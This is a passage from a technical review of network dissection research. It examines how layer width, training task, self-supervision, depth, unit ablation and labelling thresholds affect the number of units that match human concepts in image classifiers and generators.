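Another remedy is to compare equal numbers of detectors. If we picked 81 of the ResNet's 774 object detectors at random, we would expect them to cover at most about 54 different objects, and fewer if some labels are much more common than others. The standard AlexNet's 81 detectors cover 40. The gap between the networks shrinks from 44 objects to 14 or fewer, which makes the ResNet weaker evidence for the capacity explanation. To do the same calculation for the widened AlexNets, we would need to know how many units have each label.

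The ratio of unique detectors to units has the opposite bias. In the even-pool model, the ratio for objects falls from 40 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.16 to 50 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.02, even though the layer matches more objects. A curve of the count against the number of units sampled would be more informative than either the count or the ratio alone.

A literature search on layer width and concept counts found only work from 2017 to 2023, none of which repeated this experiment on a modern network. The search did not specifically target 2025 and 2026, so a recent repetition may exist.

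### Wide layers with less recognisable units

A later study, *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019), suggests a different conclusion about width. It compared narrow and wide networks by generating images that strongly activate either a single unit or a whole layer in a chosen direction, rather than by matching units to a list of concepts.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari's first networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second-to-last layer had either 20 or 2,048 units, and both networks reached 99.0% accuracy. The images for single units looked more like digits in the narrow network than in the wide one. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found no sign that even a few of the 2,048 units behaved like those in the narrow layer.

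To examine the whole layer, they recorded its activations for many digits, placed similar activations close together on a two-dimensional map, and averaged the activations within each cell of a grid. They then generated an image to match each average. In the wide network, these images separated 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop, and 7s with a crossbar from other examples of the same digit. The narrow network's images did not separate these variants, although it classified the digits equally well.

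They found a similar contrast on CIFAR-10's small photographs, this time widening all the intermediate layers. The narrow network, with 64 units in its final hidden layer, reached 83% accuracy, and the wide one, with 2,048, reached 82%. The wide layer separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, but its individual units again looked less recognisable.

These results do not directly contradict the higher count in GAP-Wide. The number of different concepts in a layer can rise even if a typical unit becomes harder to interpret, because only a few of the hundreds of extra units need to match new concepts. Gilboa and Gur-Ari also looked at randomly chosen units in non-convolutional layers and judged the images by eye. Determining how width relates to the interpretability of individual units requires scoring each unit across many networks.

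Their results are more direct evidence on whether the task limits what a layer represents. The wide layers kept information about the colour of a car and the crossbar of a 7, though neither is necessary for the right answer. A layer can therefore hold information that its task doesn't require, but the concepts that line up with single units might still be limited to what the task requires.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari tested whether the additional information was usable. They shifted MNIST digits sideways by up to 27 pixels, wrapping the images around at the edges, and trained networks to predict the shift instead of the digit. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 units to 20 layers of 250, which kept the total number of weights roughly constant. The researchers then retrained only the last layer of each network to classify the digits.

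Accuracy on the shifts hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the digits improved greatly as the networks became wider. Part of the improvement came from removing a bottleneck, since the digit images have 784 pixels and a layer of 250 units has less room to preserve them. Accuracy rose quickly up to a width of 784 and more slowly after that. At a width of 784, the network did only about as well as a classifier that used the pixels directly, so the further improvement suggests that the wide layers did more than pass the pixels on.

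In much wider layers, the number of interpretable concepts may fall instead of staying level. Gilboa and Gur-Ari point out that, under a suitable scaling of the weights, training barely changes the activations of an infinitely wide network from their random starting values. They therefore expect their method to find no interpretable images in such a network, but leave open whether very wide networks learn interpretable features in some other form.

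## Training on scenes, on objects and without labels

A layer's width limits how many of its units can match a concept, but the training task largely determines which concepts they match. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues compared the units of two AlexNets, one trained only to classify scenes and the other trained on ImageNet's objects.

### Object units in a scene network

For each unit, the researchers collected the images that activated it most strongly and highlighted the region that caused the activation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 60 of these images and wrote down what the regions had in common, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". They then marked the images that did not fit and sorted the description into one of six groups: simple elements, colours, materials and textures, shapes, objects, or scenes. Each task also included three images with very low scores for the unit,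 and workers had to mark these as not fitting before they could submit.

In the scene network, 141 of the 256 units after the fifth convolutional layer responded to objects according to these descriptions. Nine of those units responded to people, each to a different scale or activity. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other 115 units either had not finished learning or responded to textures and parts that complement the objects. The figure of 141 may be somewhat too high, because only 114 object units and 16 part units remained when new raters checked the descriptions for the later work on network dissection.

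The ImageNet network had fewer units that responded to objects, even though it was trained to name objects. Its units also covered a narrower range of concepts, with 23 of the 256 responding to dogs or parts of dogs.

The proposed explanation is that scenes are made of objects. To see which objects mattered, Zhou and colleagues took scene photographs with outlined objects and removed one object at a time until the network no longer recognised the scene. They always removed the object whose loss lowered the score for the correct scene least. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedroom photographs, compared with 28% for a wall and 21% for a window. Paintings were among the last objects left in 81% of art gallery photographs.

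Units might detect an object because it is common or because it helps to tell scenes apart. A wall, for example, appears in most indoor photographs but does little to identify the room. Zhou and colleagues tested both ideas on 8,220 fully labeled photographs from the same 205 scene classes. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with the number of scenes for which it was the best clue.

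An object's usefulness therefore predicts how many units detect it much better than its frequency does. Usefulness and frequency are probably related, though, and the study does not separate their effects. It also covers only one network, and a few objects with many units could strongly influence both correlations.

### Places against ImageNet

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2017 with automatic labels and several architectures, and again found more unique detectors after training on Places than on ImageNet. Their charts have no numbers, but the object counts in the workshop paper by Zhou and colleagues show that the gap depends on the architecture. AlexNet had detectors for 40 different objects when trained on Places and 21 when trained on ImageNet, while ResNet had detectors for 84 and 75.

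The larger number of detectors in the scene network does not fully explain the gap in AlexNet. If we picked 49 of the scene network's 81 object detectors at random, to match the number in the ImageNet network, we would expect them to cover between 25 and 34 different objects, depending on how evenly the labels are spread, which is still more than the 21 covered by the ImageNet network.

Broden's labels may still favour scene networks. All 468 of its scene labels come from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs that also supplies many of its object and part labels. A network trained to classify scenes is likely to have units that match whole scenes, and each additional scene label matched adds a unique detector to the count. ImageNet's classes include more than 100 dog breeds, which Broden merges into the single label "dog", so an ImageNet network could have a unit for every breed and gain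 only one unique detector.

Dogs also take up many units in newer networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that "dog" is the most common label in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, applied to more than 146 of 2,048 units.

The photographs used for testing can also affect the label a unit gets. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labeled 123 units of a scene-trained ResNet-18 twice, once with the ADE20K part of Broden and once with the Pascal part, whose photographs focus more on objects such as animals and vehicles. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units.

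| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that unit 239 does not respond to both pool tables and horses. They suspect that the labels differ because concepts appear at different rates in the two datasets. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. They advise testing a network on images similar to those it was trained on, which for an ImageNet network would rule out a collection rich in scenes.

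Their experiment shows only that such a bias is possible, because it doesn't compare scene training with object training. The 2014 study is some evidence that bias is not the whole explanation. Its raters could use any words, and its images were about half scenes and half objects, yet the scene network still had more object units. It is unclear how much of the gap in unique detectors would remain with a neutral set of labels. A good test would label the units of both networks using both kinds of photograph and count dog breeds separately.

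### Training without labels in 2017

In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself, for example when a network learns to restore the colours of a greyscale photograph. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve networks trained this way. The networks' tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, filling in missing regions, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a frame. Eleven of the networks were AlexNets or close variants, and one was based on VGG.

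All twelve networks trained without labels had fewer unique detectors than the Places365 AlexNet, and most had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The sound network had some object and part detectors, which may be useful for its task because people and cars make characteristic sounds. The puzzle and colourisation networks had head detectors.

The comparison also included an AlexNet with random, untrained weights. Neither of the two main papers gives the count for this network in the text. It presumably has very few object detectors, because they began to appear in the scene network only after about 10,000 training steps.

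To compare captions with other kinds of supervision, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, together with a second network that turned its output into sentences. They used photographs from the COCO dataset, each with five human-written captions. Many object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer. This fits the idea that language labels encourage object units, since captions name objects, but the experiment also changed the architecture and the photographs.

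These results apply to the self-supervised methods of the time, which also produced weaker features for other tasks. Later methods closed much of that gap, and self-supervised networks were no longer generally short of object detectors.

### Labels added in steps

*UniMoCo* (2021) tests the effect of labels more cleanly, because it trained ResNet-50 networks on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of them. The method is contrastive, meaning that the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for unrelated photographs. If labels are available, other photographs of the same class also count as matches. With no labels, the method is the same as MoCo v2, an established self-supervised method.

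The total number of detectors in the last convolutional layer rose steadily with the share of labels. Yet the network trained without labels had more detectors than a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way to name all 1,000 classes. The number of unique detectors had no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels.

So training with labels increased the number of detectors within one method, but the choice of method mattered at least as much. *UniMoCo* suggests that the number of unique detectors might show no trend because each unit counts only for its best concept label, even if it matches several concepts. Another possibility is that the additional detectors mostly have the same concept labels as other detectors, as they do in wide layers.

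### Do units match what the task needs?

Bau and colleagues proposed in 2017 that units "represent concepts required to solve the primary task". Their example was the colourisation network, which had almost no colour detectors. The network receives only greyscale images, so its units cannot respond to colour directly.

But this example is weaker evidence than it seems that the task determines what units represent, because the absence of colour detectors reflects the network's input more than the task's requirements. Predicting colours arguably requires something like a unit for "this region should be green", so if the task's requirements alone determined what units represent, we might expect colour detectors, at least near the output.

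The 0.84 correlation in the scene network and the many dog units in ImageNet networks are better evidence. But the idea can't be strictly true if "need" means only what is needed to get the answer. The wide networks studied by Gilboa and Gur-Ari retained differences that were irrelevant to the correct class, although that information was in a whole layer rather than in single units.

Zhou and colleagues tested fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues its training on a new task. They fine-tuned an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365 and a Places AlexNet on ImageNet. Both reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and reached it faster. Of the 256 fifth-layer units, 139 kept their concept in the network fine-tuned on Places365, and 135 did in the one fine-tuned on ImageNet.

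Unit 15 first responded to white dogs. As the network learned to name scenes, the unit's best label changed to "white", then "crystalline" and finally "waterfall". White fur and falling water have a similar colour and texture, so the unit probably needed less adjustment than one that first responded to, say, car wheels. Two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which are common in scene classes such as pasture and corral. When training went the other way, from scenes to objects, several units became dog detectors.

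Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed on the way from ImageNet to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Both the new task and the starting point affect the units' concepts. More than half of the units kept their concept, and most of the others changed to one that looked similar. Some of the surviving concepts may have been useful for both tasks, so this result doesn't refute the idea that units represent concepts that are useful for the task. But it makes a network's concepts hard to predict from its final task alone.

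The counts changed as the comparison of Places and ImageNet would suggest. When the ImageNet network learned scenes, the number of different objects its units detected first fell and then kept rising. That number slowly declined in the scene network as it learned ImageNet's objects. Both measurements used Broden, so any bias in its labels would affect them too.

Zhou and colleagues fed activations from each network's last convolutional layer to simple linear classifiers and tested them on other image collections. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better, though not always. But supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters when plotted, and a difference between two clusters can produce much of a correlation by itself.

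The ResNet trained on ImageNet was an exception. It gave the best results on some object-centred collections, although it had fewer different object detectors than the one trained on Places. Bau and colleagues reported that it was also the best at recognising 40 human actions. They explain that the concepts have to suit the new task, which seems plausible. Broden also doesn't count distinctions between breeds or models, which could be what helps on the object-centred collections.

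### Restarts, dropout and batch normalisation

How a network is trained can change the number of interpretable concepts even when the task and the photographs stay the same. Zhou and colleagues compared variants of the AlexNet trained to recognize 205 types of scene. Changing the random starting weights made little difference, but two common training techniques had a larger effect.

| Variant | Accuracy | Effect on the fifth layer |
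|---|---|---|
| Three restarts | About 50.0% | Similar counts |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer detectors |

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that later units cannot rely on any one of them. The baseline AlexNet used it only in the fully connected layers, yet removing it changed the convolutional units below. The papers do not explain why.

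Batch normalisation adjusts each unit's activations to a standard average and spread within each small batch of training images. Zhou and colleagues think this removes differences in scale between units, so training can easily rotate the layer's axes, with much the same effect as in their rotation test.

This explanation is an intuition and has not been tested. Batch normalisation adjusts each unit separately, so the mixing of units would have to come from training. The technique also does not always lead to a low count. ResNet and DenseNet both use it, and they had the most unique detectors of the architectures compared. Their greater depth and width may outweigh the effect.

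Zhou and colleagues also followed the baseline network during training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs. The fifth layer did not go through a texture stage before it developed object units, but individual units did change what they responded to. One went from roads to cars, and another from roads to airplanes. A unit for snowy mountains was already recognisable at step 2,446.

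Concept counts stay stable when training is restarted, which makes comparisons between tasks more reliable. But batch normalisation affects the counts, so if two networks differ in training recipe as well as task, a difference in their counts may come from the recipe.

### Supervised, CLIP and DINO networks

Recent comparisons mostly use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let the patches exchange information in every layer. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, compared four with the same design of 12 blocks and 768 units per block:

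- A supervised network learned to name the classes of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.
- CLIP learned to match images from the internet with their captions.
- DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabeled images, by a method in which one copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of another.
- MAE (masked autoencoder) learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

They labeled units with CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't need images with outlined objects. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits the images that most activate a unit. The images came from both Broden and ImageNet, which should reduce any advantage for scene networks.

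Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units whose score was above the average for their layer. This left between 309 and 331 units per layer, depending on the network, so the total number of labeled units was similar across networks. The number of different labels could still vary, and it was usually highest in the supervised network and lowest in MAE. In DINOv2, it rose sharply in the last layer.

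However, the order of the top networks depends on the cut-off. DINOv2's average score was about 0.21, against about 0.17 for the others, so the rule was stricter for DINOv2. Dorszewski and colleagues say that with one fixed cut-off for all networks, DINOv2 would stand out with more concepts. A self-supervised network therefore need no longer have far fewer concepts than a supervised one, and may have more.

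MAE follows the older pattern most closely. Its task resembles the 2017 task of filling in missing regions. It had the fewest concepts and the strongest focus on textures and materials, which accounted for almost half of the labeled units in its middle layers. DINOv2, like the supervised network, had a high share of units for animals, plants and other natural things in its late layers. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labeled units matched activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

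Knowing that a network was self-supervised is therefore not enough to predict which concepts its units will match. The particular task matters, although these four networks also learned from different images, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from that of the images.

Fine-tuning on narrower tasks reduced the number of different concepts in late layers. Dorszewski and colleagues trained the supervised, CLIP and DINOv2 networks further on either 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell. After training on blood cells, the share of colour and texture units rose, while units for objects, activities and natural things became less common. This is consistent with units adapting to the task.

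For the birds, however, the share of units for natural things rose only slightly on average. DINOv2's concepts hardly changed, though it had the highest accuracy of the three at 87%. Its existing units, or combinations of them, were apparently good enough for the task.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, compared DINOv2 with a supervised transformer using only the sign, positive or negative, of each of the 768 numbers in the final layer's summary of an image. If a number is positive for 80% of bird images and 40% of other images, its score for "bird" is (1 + 0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.70. A score of 0.5 means the sign carries no information about birds.

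They tested twelve broad classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At least one number scored above 0.70 for nine classes in DINOv2 and for eleven in the supervised network. That makes the two look similar, but some of the classes are very small. Only 11 of the photographs show flowers, and if the signs were coin flips, around seven of the 768 numbers would pass for flowers by chance. In DINOv2, nine did. The larger classes are more informative:

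| Class | Photographs | Numbers above 0.70 in DINOv2 | In the supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 118 | 0 | 8 |
| Food | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 38 | 1 | 8 |
| Reptile | 34 | 1 | 12 |
| Vehicle | 33 | 0 | 3 |

The supervised network is clearly ahead in four of these five classes. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that classification training sharpens a structure that networks already learn without labels. They describe the training objective as the only difference between the networks, but DINOv2 also learned from a different and much larger collection of images. The test also favours the supervised network because the test photographs come from the classes it learned to name. A number that separates some dog breeds from others would score poorly for "dog", just as Broden's single label hides differences between breeds.

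Both studies look at one unit or one number at a time, so they may miss much of what the networks represent. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people blindly rated single units and directions from a learned dictionary in a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. They found the directions easier to interpret in every layer.

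## From early to late layers, and from shallow to deep networks

The kind of concept a unit matches also depends on its layer's position in the network. Depth can mean either this position or the total number of layers. Researchers can study the effect of position within a single trained network, where every layer has learned from the same images and task. To study the effect of the total number of layers, they have to compare different networks, which usually differ in other ways too.

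### The five layers of AlexNet

In the AlexNet trained on 205 scene classes, people could describe about half of the units or more in every layer, but the descriptions changed from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues sorted the units whose descriptions passed the raters' check by kind of concept:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
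| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Share of the layer | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

These numbers count units, not distinct concepts. Colour and texture units make up 55 of the 57 describable units in the first layer, but only 35 of the 194 in the fifth. The number of object units rises from 22 in the second layer to 109 in the third. The third layer is only 1.5 times as wide as the second, so width explains little of that rise.

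The number of object units falls from 127 in the fourth layer to 114 in the fifth, but because the fifth layer is narrower, their share of all units rises from 33% to 45%.

A late unit combines maps computed by earlier layers, so it can respond to larger and more complex arrangements than an early one. Using automatic labels, Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Those labels are least accurate in early layers, which could exaggerate the trend, but the AlexNet table shows the same trend and is based on human descriptions.

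### Two layers of equal width in VGG-16

The 2020 dissection of VGG-16, trained on Places365, allows a cleaner comparison. The last three of its 13 convolutional layers all have 512 units, so position can vary while width stays the same. Bau and colleagues give these counts for two of them:

| Convolutional layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 70 |
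| 13th (last) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 93 |

These are counts of distinct concepts, not units. The number of object classes nearly doubles within two layers, although the width doesn't change. This is good evidence that a layer's position affects the count, at least in this network.

The number of parts peaks in the 11th layer, but the last layer has only three fewer, and a second training run might not reproduce that difference. The labelling rule could also produce it, because each unit gets only its best label and most of the part names in the 2020 list are halves of objects. If a unit in the 11th layer covers the top half of a bed and a unit in the 13th covers the whole bed, the first is counted as a part and the second as an object.

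VGG-16 also has three fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer. Their units have no activation maps to compare with outlined objects, so network dissection can't detect whether the number of object classes rises further or falls again in those layers.

### Networks that make pictures

Bau and colleagues also dissected a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns without labels to produce pictures that resemble a collection of photographs. Theirs had learned from 2.2 million photographs of kitchens, and its 15 convolutional layers turn a list of 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen. They labeled units by comparing their active regions with the objects that a segmentation network found in the finished picture, using the same thresholds as for VGG-16.

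Matches peaked in the middle of this network, at layer 5, rather than near the end. Layer 5 had 19 matches for objects, 41 for parts, 1 for materials and 6 for colours.

These figures probably count distinct concepts rather than units, though the paper is ambiguous. One sentence mentions "19 object-specific units", but the one before it refers to distinct classes, and the figures belong to a chart that lists each matched concept. In *GAN Dissection*, an earlier study of similar generators, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found 65 sofa units in a single layer of a network that generates living rooms. By comparison, 19 object units in a whole layer of 512 would be surprisingly few, even though the 2018 study used a different rule for choosing thresholds.

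On this reading, the generator has about twice as many parts as objects, while VGG-16's last layer has more than twice as many objects as parts. The training task may explain some of this difference, since a network that draws an oven has to place its door and top. But the generator makes only kitchens, which contain fewer kinds of object than 365 scene classes do. The names for halves of objects may also have raised the number of parts.

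The fall after the middle layers may also have a simpler cause, which is that the later layers have fewer units. The generator's first six layers have 512 units each, and the later ones narrow steadily to 32 units in the 14th. But width can't explain the rise from the first layer to the fifth, because those layers are equally wide.

In the first layer of the living-room generator, almost no units match an object, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. The variety of matched objects peaks in layers 4 to 6, and from layer 10 onwards the units match materials, edges and colours. Units that match objects therefore appear some distance from the pixels in both generators and classifiers. In a classifier, that means the late layers. A generator starts from random numbers that have no obvious visual meaning and ends with the pixels, so these units appear in its middle layers.

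The first layer also shows that a layer can have almost no interpretable units without lacking information. Bau and colleagues point out that a layer's activations contain everything the rest of the generator needs to produce the picture, so they must determine which objects appear in it. The first layer of the living-room network already determines whether there will be a sofa, but no single unit there matches one.

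### Five architectures

The main evidence for whole networks is a ranking of architectures by the number of different concepts in their last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues compared four architectures in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet. The widths below for GoogLeNet and DenseNet come from the standard designs.

| Network | Rank by different concepts | Layers | Units in the last convolutional layer |
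|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 152 | 2,048 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2 | 161 | 2,208 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 16 | 512 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 22 | 1,024 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 8 | 256 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. The table fits that conclusion only roughly, because VGG-16 ranks above GoogLeNet and ResNet ranks above DenseNet, even though GoogLeNet and DenseNet have more layers.

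The ranking fits an explanation by width exactly as well as one by depth. From AlexNet to DenseNet, the five networks come in the same order whether we sort them by number of layers or by the width of the last layer. The two exceptions are therefore exceptions to both explanations, and no analysis of these five ranks could separate the effects of depth and width.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) raised a similar objection in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* to Bau and colleagues' finding that networks with more detectors tended to do better on a new task. They replied that the larger networks may simply have more units, a fixed fraction of which match concepts.

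In scene networks, the number of object detectors grows roughly in proportion to layer width between AlexNet and ResNet. AlexNet's 81 object detectors make up 32% of the units in its fifth layer, and ResNet's 774 make up 38% of those in its last, so the eightfold difference in width accounts for most of the gap. The ImageNet versions fit this pattern less well, because the fraction more than doubles, from 19% in AlexNet to 42% in ResNet.

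Width probably doesn't fully explain ResNet's lead. More detectors usually mean more distinct labels, as the sampling model illustrates, but widening alone soon stopped adding many concepts to AlexNet.

Dividing the number of concepts by layer width changes the order and puts VGG-16 first. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of depth either, because it penalises wide layers. To equal AlexNet's ratio for objects, ResNet would have to match 320 different objects, more than half of the object names in Broden.

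A better comparison would use networks from the same family. ResNet-50 also ends in 2,048 units, according to the appendix by Morcos and colleagues, so dissecting both it and ResNet-152 would vary the number of layers but not the final width. Of the two, the 2017 ranking includes only ResNet-152.

A comparison of shallow and deep networks would also have to keep the training recipe the same. In 2018, Bau and colleagues dissected two versions of a generator that other researchers had trained. In one version, the network that judges the pictures during training also received statistics about each batch. This change did not alter the generator's design, but its fourth layer matched more than 40% more different objects, parts and materials.

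### Removing units from VGG-16

A unit whose active region overlaps with snow might still play no part in recognising ski resorts. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could tell one scene class from all the others, where guessing would score 50%. For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one lowered this score on the training photographs, then tested the removal of whole sets of units on photographs the network had not seen.

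The four most important units for ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means that it recognises about 7%. Removing 20 units therefore nearly eliminates the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and has almost no effect on how well it recognises other scenes.

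The other classes behave similarly. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

This result alone is weak evidence about concepts, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance and not by their labels. It could hold even if none of the important units matched a concept. But they also counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important, and units that were important to many classes had higher IoUs, meaning they matched concepts better, than units that were important to one class or none. This makes sense if trees and snow help to identify many kinds of scene, though it is only a correlation.

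An experiment on a generator of church pictures is more direct, because the researchers selected units by concept. They took the 20 units in the fourth layer with the highest IoU for trees and set them to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in the walls that the trees had hidden.

Overlap with a concept, measured by IoU, is an imperfect guide to what a unit does. In 2018, Bau and colleagues searched directly for the units with the largest effect on trees, and removing those had a stronger effect than removing the units with the highest IoU. Some objects were also harder to remove than others. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units could erase most of the people or curtains, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer.

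### Selective units that seem not to matter

Morcos and colleagues came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measured how strongly each unit favours a single class of image:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) ÷ (sum of the two)

A unit's class selectivity is 1 if it is active for only one class, and 0 if its average activation is the same for every class. Researchers removed units one at a time from three networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on CIFAR-10's small photographs, and one on ImageNet, and compared each unit's selectivity with how much removing it hurt the network's performance.

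A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it caused. The correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. More selective units therefore tended to matter less in the CIFAR-10 network, but nearly all of this effect came from early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units may even be harmful, and that studying networks by focusing on them may be misleading.

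Much of the disagreement arises because Morcos and colleagues measured performance over all classes together, while the VGG-16 experiment looked at one class at a time. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured both in an AlexNet trained on Places365. Removing a bed unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 23 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.06 points.

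Many units resemble the bed unit. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, erasing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes will always find some damage, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which they erased random directions in the layer instead of units. That did less damage to any single class.

They confirmed that removing more selective units harms overall accuracy less. But removing these units does more harm to the class that suffers most, and the same is true, less strongly, of units with a high IoU.

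The two studies also concern different properties. Trees appear in many scenes, so a good tree unit might have an average activation of 2 for forests and 1 for the other classes. Its selectivity would be (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 0.33, which is low even though it detects trees reliably. Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for features, so their result doesn't show that concept detectors are unimportant. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) attribute some of the field's conflicting conclusions to selectivity measures that give different results.

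Removing units with a high IoU did less harm to overall accuracy in AlexNet, but in VGG-16 such units were important to more classes, so removing them should do more harm overall. This inconsistency may reflect a difference between the networks, or a unit may be among the four most important for many classes even though removing it lowers accuracy only slightly on each.

Concept labels help predict which class depends most on a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights. They used the units of three networks to train a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which class's accuracy would drop most if the unit were removed. The classifier was right for 38.7% of the units in the other two networks, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. Class selectivity predicted the class about equally well,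 at 38.1%.

In another experiment, they trained the network with dropout applied to half of the fifth layer's units as well. Removing any one unit afterwards reduced accuracy on individual classes much less, but the number of interpretable units also fell sharply and the network's accuracy dropped by 2%. This suggests that units match concepts more often when training lets them specialise.

Removing one unit at a time can also understate what a concept contributes, because other units may detect the same concept. AlexNet, for instance, has several units that detect lamps, and ResNet has about nine detectors for each object it matches. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units most useful for a class at once, accuracy on that class fell by about 28%, while removing random sets of units had a negligible effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives redundancy among units as one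 reason single-unit removal can mislead.

Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place, because it learned to rely on the units it then loses. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. Less selective networks coped better with natural corruptions of the images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that networks trained to be more selective were instead more robust to adversarial attacks, and that selectivity matters for learning mainly in the first passes through the training data. These experiments all concern selectivity for classes, so a penalty on matches with concepts such as snow or beds would test more directly whether a network needs the units that network dissection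 counts.

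## Recounting the same units under other rules

Which units network dissection counts depends partly on the network and partly on the counting rule, which sets how strong an activation must be, how much overlap is enough, and which labels are available. Several groups have changed the rule without changing the network, and their counts differ widely.

### Moving the activation threshold

Network dissection normally uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.25% to 4% on the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on 205 scene classes. Below 0.5% they found fewer objects, because the active regions were too small to match some of them. With larger values, more units got generic labels such as colours and textures. For example, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses, but with a larger value the best label for both is "brown".

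Much of this is arithmetic. An IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one, which is why the 0.5% threshold can exclude very common concepts. A looser threshold lets them in. Suppose that horses cover 0.3% of all pixels and brown covers 10%:

| Share of positions where the unit is active | Highest possible IoU for "horse" | Highest possible IoU for "brown" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 |
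| 4% | 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |

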